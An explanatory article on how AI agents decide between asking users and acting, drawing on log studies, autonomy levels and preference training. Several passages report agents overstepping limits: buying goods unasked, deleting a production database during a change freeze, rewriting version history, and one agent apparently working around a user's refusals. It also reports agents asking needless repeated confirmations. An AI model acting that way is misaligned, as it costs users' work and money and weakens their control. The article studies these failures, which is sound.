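# Learning when an AI agent should ask and when it should act, from users who object to both

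## The choice between asking and acting

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that uses tools to take actions such as editing files, sending messages and buying things. People's requests leave a lot out, so the agent must often choose between asking the user a question and acting on its best reading of the request. Users complain about both. Suppose a user tells an agent to save the notes of a meeting, and the agent stops to ask what to name the file. The user, who has already turned to other work, comes back and types "just pick one". Later that day, the same user tells the agent to sort out a delivery date with a supplier, and the agent sends an email accepting a two-week delay. The user, who never saw a draft, is furious and tells the agent to stop doing things without asking.

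Suppose a user complains when an agent asks about file names, and complains again when it sends an email without showing it to them first. If the agent learns from the first complaint to ask less, it becomes more likely to send the next email unseen. If it learns from the second to ask more, it will soon ask about file names again. A builder needs terms that distinguish the two cases before they can learn anything useful from this user.

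### Questions, approvals and stakes

The question about the file name was a *clarifying question*, which an agent asks to find out what the user wants when the request leaves something open. In the afternoon, the user wanted a *confirmation request*, which asks for approval of an action the agent has already chosen. An agent asks a clarifying question only when it notices that something is unclear, but a confirmation request also exposes mistakes the agent had no reason to suspect, because the user sees the email before it goes to the supplier.

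Clarifying questions and confirmation requests are both common in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops work, based on Claude's classification of a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it wanted to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. If offering a choice counts as a clarifying question, such questions outnumber confirmation requests by about four to one. Claude Code's default settings also require the user to approve each action, so an approval prompt can come from the surrounding software as well as from the model.

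The *stakes* of an action are what the user loses if the agent acts on a wrong reading, including whatever it takes to undo the action. *Reversibility* is how fully and easily the user can undo it. High stakes and irreversibility often go together, but not always. Permanently deleting a scratch file is irreversible but harmless, while a wrong figure in a budget takes seconds to correct but may do great damage if somebody acts on it first. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, so the share of irreversible calls may well be higher for an agent that handles correspondence.

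*Over-asking* is asking when the expected benefit of the answer is smaller than the burden on the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who oversees several agents, and it counts separately the interruption, the time it takes to answer, and each period a task stays unfinished. In the paper's opening example, one coding agent asks which time zone defines a business day, and another asks whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both questions are sensible, but both agents have stopped, and the same person has to answer them one at a time. The agents in the model can also search for the answer, and if it is already in past orders or a project's issue history, the user's reply may add very little.

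*Unilateral action* is acting without asking when the user wanted the agent to ask. It depends on what that particular user wanted, whereas over-asking is defined by weighing a question's benefits against its drawbacks. An agent that estimates these benefits and drawbacks well for the average user can therefore still act unilaterally with a user who wanted to be asked.

The public record of agents' failures covers unilateral action much better than over-asking. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, gathered 695 documented incidents from two public repositories and coded 261 as boundary violations, a broad category for agents that reach further or do more than the user understood they had delegated. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In another incident in the collection, Replit's coding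 agent deleted a company founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. Over-asking is not among the taxonomy's twelve failure modes, because the repositories collect cases of harm and public controversy, and a needless question about a file name causes neither. Anyone who tuned an agent on incident reports alone would therefore conclude that it should ask more.

### Why no fixed rate of asking works

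Letting the user choose how often the agent asks does not solve the problem, because the rate doesn't determine which steps the agent asks about. Suppose a day has 100 steps at which the agent could stop, and the user wants a question at five of them. An agent that stops at a random 5% of the steps will, on average, ask 4.75 needless questions and act without asking at 4.75 of the steps where the user wanted a question. Raising the rate to 20% increases the needless questions to 19 and reduces the unilateral actions only to 4. An agent that stops at exactly the right five steps also asks 5% of the time, but it makes neither kind of mistake.

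Real agents sometimes ask when they don't need to, even though they don't ask at random. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer for varied users, 53% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had already stated.

A rule that names actions, such as "show me every email before it goes out", works better than a rate. It would have prevented the afternoon's quarrel, but it would also hold up every one-line acknowledgement and meeting reminder, and the user would soon complain about that. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, weighs rules against judgment in general terms. Rules are predictable and breaches are easy to spot, but rigid rules give poor results in situations their writers did not foresee. The document favours firm rules mainly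 where errors are severe enough for predictability to matter most. Applied to the working day, that argument supports a short list of actions that always need approval, with everything else left to an estimate of what is at stake.

### Mixed-initiative interaction

Researchers in human-computer interaction use the term *mixed-initiative interaction* for arrangements in which person and machine can each take the lead. Marti Hearst, introducing the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), describes it as a flexible strategy in which each side contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. Jiang and Arkin (2015), who apply the idea to robots, object that the standard definitions never explain what "initiative" is, and use a dictionary definition, the power or opportunity to act or take charge before others do. By that definition, asking a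 question is also taking the initiative. The agent that asked about the file name took charge of the user's attention, so "when in doubt, ask" is not a neutral policy, even though it appears to be one.

The term "mixed-initiative" goes back at least to Carbonell's MIT doctoral thesis, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues* (1970). The research tradition took shape in the 1990s out of an argument about who should be in control. In the debates published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended interfaces in which users act on visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. He argued that users who feel in control can take responsibility for their decisions. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab replied that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate, much as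 they hand a car to a mechanic without wanting to know each step of the repair. She conceded that agents would still need good interfaces beneath them and that users "must never feel out of control".

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, sets out twelve principles for combining the two approaches. One is to use dialogue to settle important uncertainties while considering the cost of "potentially bothering a user needlessly". Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then weighed the expected costs and benefits to decide whether to do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. If it could not settle on a day, it displayed the whole week, because Horvitz recommends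 doing less but doing it correctly. If the user ignored its question, it withdrew.

LookOut had an easier job than a present-day agent in one respect, because the most it did was fill in a form that the user could still edit and had to save. A wrong guess caused a few seconds of irritation. An agent that can send the email has the same three options, but acting on a wrong guess can do far more harm. Guessing what users want is also still difficult. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, introduces its test of clarifying questions with Horvitz's complaint about "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users".

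### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the best-developed vocabulary for how much an agent does by itself. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. This is separate from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. The paper's five levels are named after the user's role, and it compares them by following one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five.

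| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and consults the user about direction and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over. |
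| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it cannot proceed, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its activity log and switch it off. |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in much the same way as clarifying questions and confirmation requests. When it is time to format the report, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent has already picked a short bulleted document and asks only for a yes or no.

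The levels that Feng and colleagues define describe agents, and they intend them for certificates that cap how autonomously an agent may behave. They do not propose giving each user one level as a setting, and their advice shows why that would be too coarse. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that takes expertise and level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions, and an ordinary working day contains both. The user in the example wants to be an observer of file names and an approver of emails to suppliers. Level 4 seems to cover both wishes, since an approver hears only about consequential actions. But the agent then has to recognise which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues list that among their open questions.

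Usage data also cast doubt on a single scale from less to more autonomy. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The first finding would place experienced users closer to the "more autonomy" end of the scale, and the second closer to the "less autonomy" end. The data compare users with different amounts of experience rather than tracking the same people over time, but they suggest that people who hand over more actions keep watching.

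It is therefore more useful to define an *autonomy level* as a set than as a number. The set contains the actions an agent may take for a given user without asking first. This user's set includes naming files and drafting emails, but not sending an email that commits the company to anything. Numbered levels always have an order, even when neither of two users has granted more autonomy than the other. For example, one person may let an agent send routine email but never touch the accounts, while a colleague may want the reverse.

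### How training shapes the choice

A language model writes text one piece at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece based on the text so far, and the software around it selects one. In an agent, some of that text consists of tool commands, which the software carries out. Asking the user a question and sending an email are therefore two possible continuations of the same text, and training determines how probable each one is.

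Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict large amounts of text, and often train it further on examples of good responses, which it learns to imitate. For many requests nobody can write down the one right response, but people can say which of two they prefer. *Preference learning* means fitting a model of what people want from their choices, ratings, corrections or complaints. In the usual version, raters compare pairs of responses to the same request, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, that gives every response a score r. The scores have to reproduce the raters' choices, commonly through this formula:

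P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, a rater has an even chance of picking A. If A leads by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by two, about 88%. If raters prefer responses that ask a question, the reward model learns to score those responses highly, whether or not a busy user would welcome the question. Developers usually pool the judgments of many raters, so the scores roughly reflect an average person's preferences and help little when a user's limits are unusual.

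*Reinforcement learning* uses the scores to train the model. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from a reward model or from a direct check, for instance whether a program passes its tests. An agent may take dozens of actions in one attempt and receive a single reward at the end, so it takes many attempts to determine whether a question in the middle helped. The agent has no incentive to respect anything the reward leaves out. For example, if the reward measures only whether the task got done, the agent isn't penalized for needless questions. If nobody is there to answer during training, a question can never help, and the agent learns to stop asking. Developers can have a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user, answer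 instead.

Companies combine these methods. Anthropic says it aligns Claude using documents that agree with its constitution, demonstrations of good responses to difficult questions, and a varied set of reinforcement-learning environments. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic says it also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but concedes that Claude may still ask unnecessary ones or stop at the wrong moments.

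### The order of the work

When a user objects both to needless questions and to actions taken without asking, training the agent comes late in the process, because a developer can't reward good questions before deciding which questions are good. The developer first has to find both kinds of complaint, including those the user never put into words, in the *interaction log*, the record of the user's messages, the agent's replies and actions, and the user's reactions. The developer then needs a rule for when a question is worth interrupting the user. For each action, the rule depends on what is at stake, how reversible the action is, and how likely the agent is to have misread the request.

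The builder can use those estimates to learn the user's *asking threshold*, the expected loss above which the agent should ask. A complaint like "You should have asked me" reveals little about the threshold unless the builder knows how much was at risk. The builder then has to apply the threshold both in training the model and in designing the product's previews, undo and approval rules. Finally, the builder has to test the agent and count needless questions and unilateral actions separately, because an agent can improve a combined score by reducing one while increasing the other.

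## Finding both complaints in interaction logs

Users rarely complain explicitly about an agent's questions. "Just pick one" is an ordinary reply to a question about a file name, so a search for angry words would miss it, though it would find the message about the supplier. To recognise either complaint, a developer has to read the user's message alongside the agent's previous action, and sometimes an instruction from an hour earlier.

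### What to record

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for breakdowns in 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, from 1,639 public code repositories. About 12,200 sessions were in code editors and 8,300 in terminals, where developers tend to delegate broader tasks. The paper analyzes episodes, each made up of one breakdown together with the request, the agent's action and the developer's reaction. A language model, GPT-5.4, reads each whole session to find the episodes, because an objection in turn 8 may make sense only alongside an instruction in turn 3.

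A single message is too small a unit to label because it lacks context, and a whole session is too large because one label can't represent a user who objected to a question in the morning and to an email in the afternoon. Long sessions may not fit into the model's input, so Tang and colleagues cut the middle out of long agent turns but kept every user message whole. When they reran 30 sessions without cuts, 82% of the episodes that appeared in either run appeared in both.

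Each record contains a short description, a confidence rating and at least one quotation with its turn number. It also shows whether the agent went against an explicit instruction, an unstated intention or both. The quotations matter most for reusing the records. A category such as "constraint violation" reflects what the original researchers cared about, but a developer who has the user's words can re-sort the same episodes to answer a different question.

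The record for an agent that draws both complaints also needs fields for whether the agent asked before it acted and what exactly the user objected to. A user who objects to a result may not mind that the agent didn't ask. In one of Tang and colleagues' episodes, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took this for a request and changed the format, and the developer replied that the whole presentation should be in landscape. We can't tell from this reply whether the developer would have welcomed a question, and a plain explanation would have been better than either changing the format or asking. A cautious coder would label an episode as unilateral action only if the user mentions the missing question or approval, or had earlier told the agent to ask. Coders need the same care with complaints about questions, counting "yes, and stop asking me" as evidence of over-asking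 but not "yes" alone.

### Keeping the model's opinions out

GPT-5.4 first produced 29,896 candidate episodes. Tang and colleagues inspected 100 of them by hand and found two recurring errors. Some episodes reported a fault that the developer hadn't objected to, and others reported one that the log couldn't show, such as a failure to edit a file when the software might have recorded the edit elsewhere. They added a second stage, in which the model receives only the record and its quotations and checks whether the quotations support the claim. This stage kept 16,118 episodes, or 54%.

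In about 4% of the rejected records, close to 600, GPT-5.4 criticised the agent's style of collaboration, for example because it "should have asked first", although the developer had not expressed that preference. In another 15%, it objected to an unrequested action that the developer had not complained about. A one-stage pipeline would have counted all of these as users' complaints, and an agent trained on them would have learned when to ask from GPT-5.4's judgments rather than users'.

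When Tang and colleagues removed the second prompt's definitions of eight kinds of invalid claim, leaving only the general criterion, the share of records that passed rose from 56% to 74%. They checked 30 of the newly admitted records by hand and found that 27 were false.

Two human annotators reviewed 200 of the final episodes. Every quotation appeared word for word in the original session, and 93% of the records described a genuine breakdown. The annotators also rated how completely the pipeline found episodes in 30 sessions, from 0 (it missed valid episodes) to 2 (it found them all), and the average was 1.77. These results are good evidence that the episodes are real and somewhat weaker evidence that the pipeline missed few visible ones. Neither check covers complaints that users never typed.

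### What the 16,118 episodes contain

The most common breakdown is the constraint violation, in which the agent breaks an explicit instruction. It occurs in 38.33% of the episodes and includes both complaints. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, and others marked tasks as done without the approval developers had required. Tang and colleagues don't count either complaint separately, so the 38.33% doesn't measure how often agents ask too much or act without permission. They have released their labels, with full quotations where a repository's licence allows it, so other researchers could sort at least the fully quoted episodes by complaint.

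*Self-initiated overreach*, in which the agent does more than the developer requested, occurs in 10.20% of episodes. Typically the agent treats a question as permission to change code, as it did with the slide, or broadens a narrow task by adding unwanted infrastructure. This category is closer to unilateral action but not identical to it, because a developer who objects to extra work may have wanted the agent to ask about it or may have wanted it left undone.

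In 26.95% of episodes the agent misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those the request left out something important, so a clarifying question might have helped in about 12% of all episodes. In one of them, a developer asked for pagination, got a page that scrolls endlessly, and then had to ask how to reach the next page. An episode can have several labels, and 39% of the overreach episodes also involve a misreading.

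In 90.50% of episodes, the breakdown only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. In 8.44%, the agent did easily reversible damage to the code or the project. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes. In most of these, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation, or by rewriting a project's version history and deleting unsaved work. In another case, according to the developer, the agent's changes to a login system destroyed existing users' data.

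The count of 11 severe cases is uncertain because severity was the hardest thing to label. GPT-5.4's label matched the researchers' agreed label in only 64% of a sample of 100, and the two researchers' labels matched each other in 71%. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the two models' labels differed mainly on whether an episode had only wasted effort or had done reversible damage. Both models put hard-to-reverse cases below 2%, but 2% of 16,118 would be about 320 cases.

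The log rarely shows how an episode ended. Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected. When a developer says nothing more about a problem, they may have accepted the result, fixed the problem themselves or given up.

### Interruptions, pushback and approvals

Developers who can't analyse whole sessions might instead count events that software records automatically, such as interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest public collection of such data, with almost 18,000 coding sessions in its September 2026 version. The collection isn't independent of the previous study, by Tang and colleagues, which drew 5,785 sessions from an earlier release. In the sessions that used Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished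 in 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

The pushback figure doesn't show that Claude Code asks far too little. It combines corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work, and it also counts users who change their minds. A question beforehand would not have prevented most bugs. The labels also have no category for objecting to a question, and "just pick one" fits none of the three kinds of pushback well. The labelling is also rough. Two people agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94% of cases, but the model that labelled the full dataset matched the agreed human answer in only 79%. Baumann and colleagues advise further validation before anyone relies on these labels.

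Interruptions are also ambiguous. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, in the same study that examined why Claude Code stops by itself. The most common reasons on each side were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
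| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was too slow, got stuck or overdid things | 17% |
| To ask about a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The table doesn't list acting without permission among the reasons users interrupted Claude. Such cases may be among the corrections, or among the 32% of interruptions that the table leaves out. Users who had enough help or changed the requirements weren't complaining about the agent. Those who wanted to take the next step themselves are harder to classify, because a user who insists on deploying their own code is setting a limit on the agent, even if they don't complain.

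Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new users do, even though they also use automatic approval more. This doesn't necessarily mean they complain more about unilateral action. Anthropic's main explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand and so have less reason to interrupt later. It adds that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Because software is unusually easy to test and review, Anthropic notes, people in other fields may be slower to switch from approving each action to interrupting when needed.

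The timing of an interruption helps developers interpret it. Baumann and colleagues looked at the last tool the agent used before each interruption. In 14.7% of cases it was the tool that marks the end of planning, although that tool accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. At that point the agent has a plan and hasn't yet changed any code. Many of these users were evidently redirecting a plan they could see, which is what a confirmation request is for. A developer who counted these interruptions as evidence of unilateral action would penalise the agent for stopping at a useful moment.

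An approval can be weak evidence of what a user wants, even though clicking "allow" is an explicit choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners about such decisions, followed by a survey of 115. A third of those who answered the questions on permissions had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee described approving things without much thought when in a rush to deliver. People approve the great majority of permission prompts, so a log will contain many approvals that reflect only fatigue or hurry. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. A denial takes more effort and is probably better evidence, but it is often unclear whether the user objects to that one command or to the whole approach.

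A change to the product can also look like a change in what users want. When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), most individual and team plans have since moved to a mode in which an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. If complaints about approval prompts fell between the spring and autumn of 2026, the new default could explain the drop even if the model's judgment had not improved.

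### Choosing a denominator

Suppose a log contains 40 questions and 2,000 actions that the agent took without asking, and the user complained about eight of the questions and eight of the actions. The user therefore objected to one question in five but only one in 250 of the actions. If the developer halves the number of questions without choosing them any better, complaints about questions should drop to about four. Complaints per session would fall, but the user would still object to one question in five.

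Over-asking complaints should therefore be divided by the number of questions and confirmation requests, and complaints about unilateral action by the number of actions taken without asking. Most of those 2,000 actions will be harmless ones, such as opening a file, so it makes sense to count actions that send, delete, publish or spend something separately. Otherwise an agent could lower its complaint rate for unilateral action by opening more files.

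The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In Tang and colleagues' data, constraint violations make up a larger share of episodes in terminals (49%) than in code editors (32%), but editor sessions had more episodes per user turn (0.132, compared with 0.051 in terminals). Multiplying the shares by these rates gives roughly four constraint violations per hundred user turns in editors and two and a half in terminals. The estimate is crude, but the direction is fairly clear. Similarly, constraint violations have grown as a share of all episodes since early 2025 while the overall rate of episodes per turn has fallen, so the growing share doesn't show that agents break instructions more often.

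Collections of incidents have no usable denominator. Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 records in two public repositories and kept only those in which a deployed agent had caused a failure or harm to the people using or encountering it. Boundary violations make up 38% of the resulting 695 incidents, almost exactly the share of constraint violations in the coding sessions. The resemblance is a coincidence, because the incident figure is a share of events that somebody thought worth reporting publicly, while the coding figure is a share of ordinary friction at work. Neither figure includes the occasions when an agent kept within its limits. Wang and colleagues state that their counts describe the public record, not how often each failure occurs.

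More searching in the same repositories wouldn't fix the imbalance. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 more qualifying incidents, which suggests about 230 in all. All 23 fitted existing failure modes, so over-asking was still missing. Incident collections are still useful for finding rare and damaging unilateral actions, which a developer might never see in a few thousand ordinary sessions.

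### Complaints that never reach the log

Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only if the developer responds to it in the conversation. This deliberately excludes silent rejection, such as when someone corrects a file or closes the window without comment. It probably excludes some kinds of breakdown more than others, since people tend to object when an agent breaks an instruction but may fix a small coding error without mentioning it. Over-asking is probably undercounted too, because answering a needless question is often quicker than complaining about it, and the log will show only a polite answer.

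Data from outside the conversation can recover part of this. SWE-chat links each session to the code the developer finally saved to the project, and users had deleted nearly 30% of the lines the agents wrote. Some of those deletions are silent rejections, though the data don't show why users made them. Similarly, a product that handles correspondence could check whether users rewrite the agent's drafts before sending them. It could also record how long users take to answer the agent's questions and whether they just accept the suggested option. A long series of accepted suggestions would be a sign that the agent was asking too often, or possibly that the user had stopped reading.

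Abandoned sessions are harder to recover. If a developer throws away everything the agent produced, SWE-chat never receives the log, so the dataset may underrepresent the most dissatisfied users. Baumann and colleagues estimated how much this could affect their ratings of session success, which average 73 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions were missing because they had been abandoned, and each deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 59.

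Reviewers can also look for faults whether or not the user complained. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a bad-tempered simulated user, and has a language model review each agent's 32 complete sessions. One set of reviews assesses how pleasant the agent is to work with. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 14 of these 32 reviews mentioned a group of faults that included unnecessary confirmation loops, edits made before approval, and mislabelled or skipped steps. The published summary doesn't show how many sessions had each fault, or whether any had both unnecessary confirmation loops and edits made before approval.

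The result shows that one model can both ask needlessly and act too early within a single set of tasks, so the two complaints needn't come from two different agents. It is much weaker evidence about people, because the users and the reviewer were simulated and the procedure had no step like Tang and colleagues' second stage, which removed opinions that no user had expressed. Judgments of pleasantness also depended on the judge. When Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compare the same two agents, one built on each model, the two judges reached opposite verdicts on pleasantness in 11 cases, and in all 11 each preferred the agent built on its own model. The finding about edits before approval is more reliable than the one about unnecessary confirmations, because a reviewer can check edits against the scenario's instructions, whereas calling a confirmation "unnecessary"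 requires a judgment about what the user would have wanted.

### Linking complaints to one person

Suppose that 30 of a product's 100 users complain about needless questions and 30 complain about unilateral actions. Anywhere from 0 to 30 users could be making both complaints. If nobody makes both, the developer has two groups with opposite tastes, and a setting that lets people choose more or fewer questions might satisfy both groups. If the same 30 people make both, the setting will help nobody, because they want fewer questions about some things and more about others. The totals are the same in either case, so the developer needs to know who made each complaint.

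Every record needs a stable pseudonym for the user, along with the date, the kind of action, and whether the agent asked. Removing all user identifiers before analysis to protect privacy would make it impossible to tell how many users make both complaints. Grouping by project is a poor substitute. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same repository also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. The difference could reflect a developer's habits, a difficult codebase, or several people working on it. Anthropic's comparison by experience groups users by how many sessions they have had, but doesn't show who makes which complaint.

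None of the studies covered here measures how many people make both complaints. The closest evidence is an interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study, who reads each permission request, approves or refuses it by hand, and finds this "exhausting". The same person had refused several requests from the coding agent Codex, which was in a mode where it was supposed to ask. After a while it stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee felt that it had "worked around" the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent can legitimately look for another route after a refusal, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this one had respected the limits. Even so, this is clearly a complaint about an agent acting without asking. It is one person's recollection, from a study of volunteers, so it shows that the combination exists but not how common it is.

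SWE-chat could provide a first estimate of how often the same users make both complaints. It contains sessions from 589 users, 78% of whom contributed more than one, and its logs record 8,601 uses of the tool agents use to ask the user a question. Researchers would have to label the reactions to those questions, find the complaints about actions taken without asking, and match the two by user. The questions average about 15 per person and are probably spread very unevenly, so the data might show how often the two complaints occur together across the group but reveal little about any one user's limits.

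## Why the same person objects to both

A user who complains that an agent asked about a file name, and later that it sent an email without showing them first, may be consistent. A mistake in the email may do far more harm than a mistake in the file name, or the user may want different treatment at work and at home. Something may have gone wrong between the two complaints and made the user more cautious. The user may also object to unasked actions only when they turn out badly, or may describe what they want inaccurately. Developers need to know which explanation applies, because a rule that treats emails differently from file names will not help a user who actually distinguishes between customers and family.

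### The actions differ in stakes or reversibility

The most direct evidence that one person wants different things for different actions comes from Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, for five everyday tasks. Every student did all five, so differences between the tasks can't come from comparing different people. OpenClaw sent the email in the second task without showing it to the student first. After each task the students gave ratings from 1 to 5, with these averages:

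| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

High stakes alone did not make these students want the agent to ask. The researchers had classed the email as a moderate-stakes task and the assignment check as a high-stakes one, since an error could mean handing in the wrong file for a grade. Yet after the email, the students trusted the agent less (p = .005, r = .64) and wanted it to ask much more (p < .001, r = .77) than after the assignment check. Both effects are large by the usual convention (r above 0.5).

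It is harder to say what does explain the difference between the two tasks. Pochampally and colleagues point out that the email was both irreversible and visible to someone else, and that the tasks also differed in the kind of action and its social consequences. To separate these factors, a study would have to vary reversibility and visibility independently while keeping the stakes constant. The paper's design table also lists the assignment check as irreversible, but the agent only named a file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. The contrast may therefore be between acting and giving advice.

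The students also rated the email the least successful task, which could explain part of the fall in trust but probably doesn't explain why they wanted to be asked. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One admitted having told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have stopped for a review, so an instruction to send an email evidently doesn't imply approval of whatever the agent writes.

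Stakes and reversibility explain only part of how much autonomy people want an agent to have. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people how much autonomy they would give a car's assistant for each of 14 functions. The scale ran from 0 (the driver does it alone) through 2 (the car acts after approval) to 4 (the car acts by itself). Averages ranged from 0.53 for starting a film to 2.77 for giving a weather update. People tended to choose lower levels for functions they considered dangerous, socially risky or intrusive. But changing the song averaged only 1.11, below overtaking another car at 1.48, even though a wrong song is harmless and quick to correct, perhaps because people like choosing their own music.

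Differences between the functions accounted for 20% of the variation in these answers, and differences between people for another 20%. The remaining 60% was a mix of individual preferences about particular functions and noise. Each person answered only once per function, so the share due to noise is unknown. Still, knowing that someone is generally cautious and that most people want control over text messages only partly predicts that person's answer about text messages. The survey named the functions without describing any situation, and people answered about imagined use.

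*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a prototype that recognises medicines and records doses. One asked for confirmation before recording, another recorded the dose and offered an undo button, and the third did everything by itself. Of the 32 people who tried all three, 17 ranked the undo version first, 12 the confirmation version, and only 3 full automation. They also rated full automation the least interruptive, so most were willing to accept some interruption in return for control.

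The interviews are more informative about people who object to both. Five of the 11 older adults You and Zhou interviewed preferred full automation, some of them because repeated confirmations and small buttons were a burden. Three of those five still wanted to confirm exceptions, such as a possible wrong medicine, a changed dose or an online payment. These three had both complaints, depending on what was at stake. However, the study was a single session with placebo or empty containers, and nobody's health depended on the result.

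If this explanation is right for a given user, the log will contain, within the same weeks, both objections to questions about minor, reversible actions and objections to the agent acting without asking when the action was consequential or affected other people. If the user objected to being asked about one routine email and then to not being asked about another equally routine one, that would be evidence against the explanation.

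### The situation differs

The same action can be welcome in one setting and unwelcome in another. A user may be happy for an agent to answer a sister's message without review but insist on reading every message to a customer. None of the studies in this section tests that directly. The only email in the student study went to a professor. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the sender of an email was important, and people were slightly more inclined to want AI help when replying to important senders. The effect was too weak to be statistically reliable, and wanting help with a draft is different from letting an agent send it.

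The evidence about timing is better. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), Oh, Do and colleagues showed 30 students and working professionals scenarios in which an agent starts useful work without a request. Only 26.7% of responses accepted correct work that competed with what the user was doing, while 97.8% accepted flawed work that the agent did while the user slept. Much of that gap arose because the immediate help delayed the user's task or used up resources it needed. When the researchers removed this conflict and left only a ten-minute review, 64.4% still preferred the work to happen overnight, which is a fairer measure of how much timing alone matters. Questions take attention too, so a user may resent one an hour before a deadline but answer it gladly the next morning.

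A developer would look for complaints about the same kind of action that vary with the recipient, the project or the time of day. Work messages often have more at stake than family ones, so a difference between settings may only be a difference in stakes. To tell which it is, the developer needs cases where the work message matters less, such as a trivial acknowledgement to a customer and a delicate message to relatives about an illness. A user who wants to see the acknowledgement but not the message to relatives is distinguishing work from family. If the user wants to see only the message to relatives, stakes are the better explanation.

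### A bad experience changes the person

A user may tell the agent in March to stop asking questions, then want it to ask about everything in April after it sends the wrong figures to a client. Both complaints are accurate when the user makes them.

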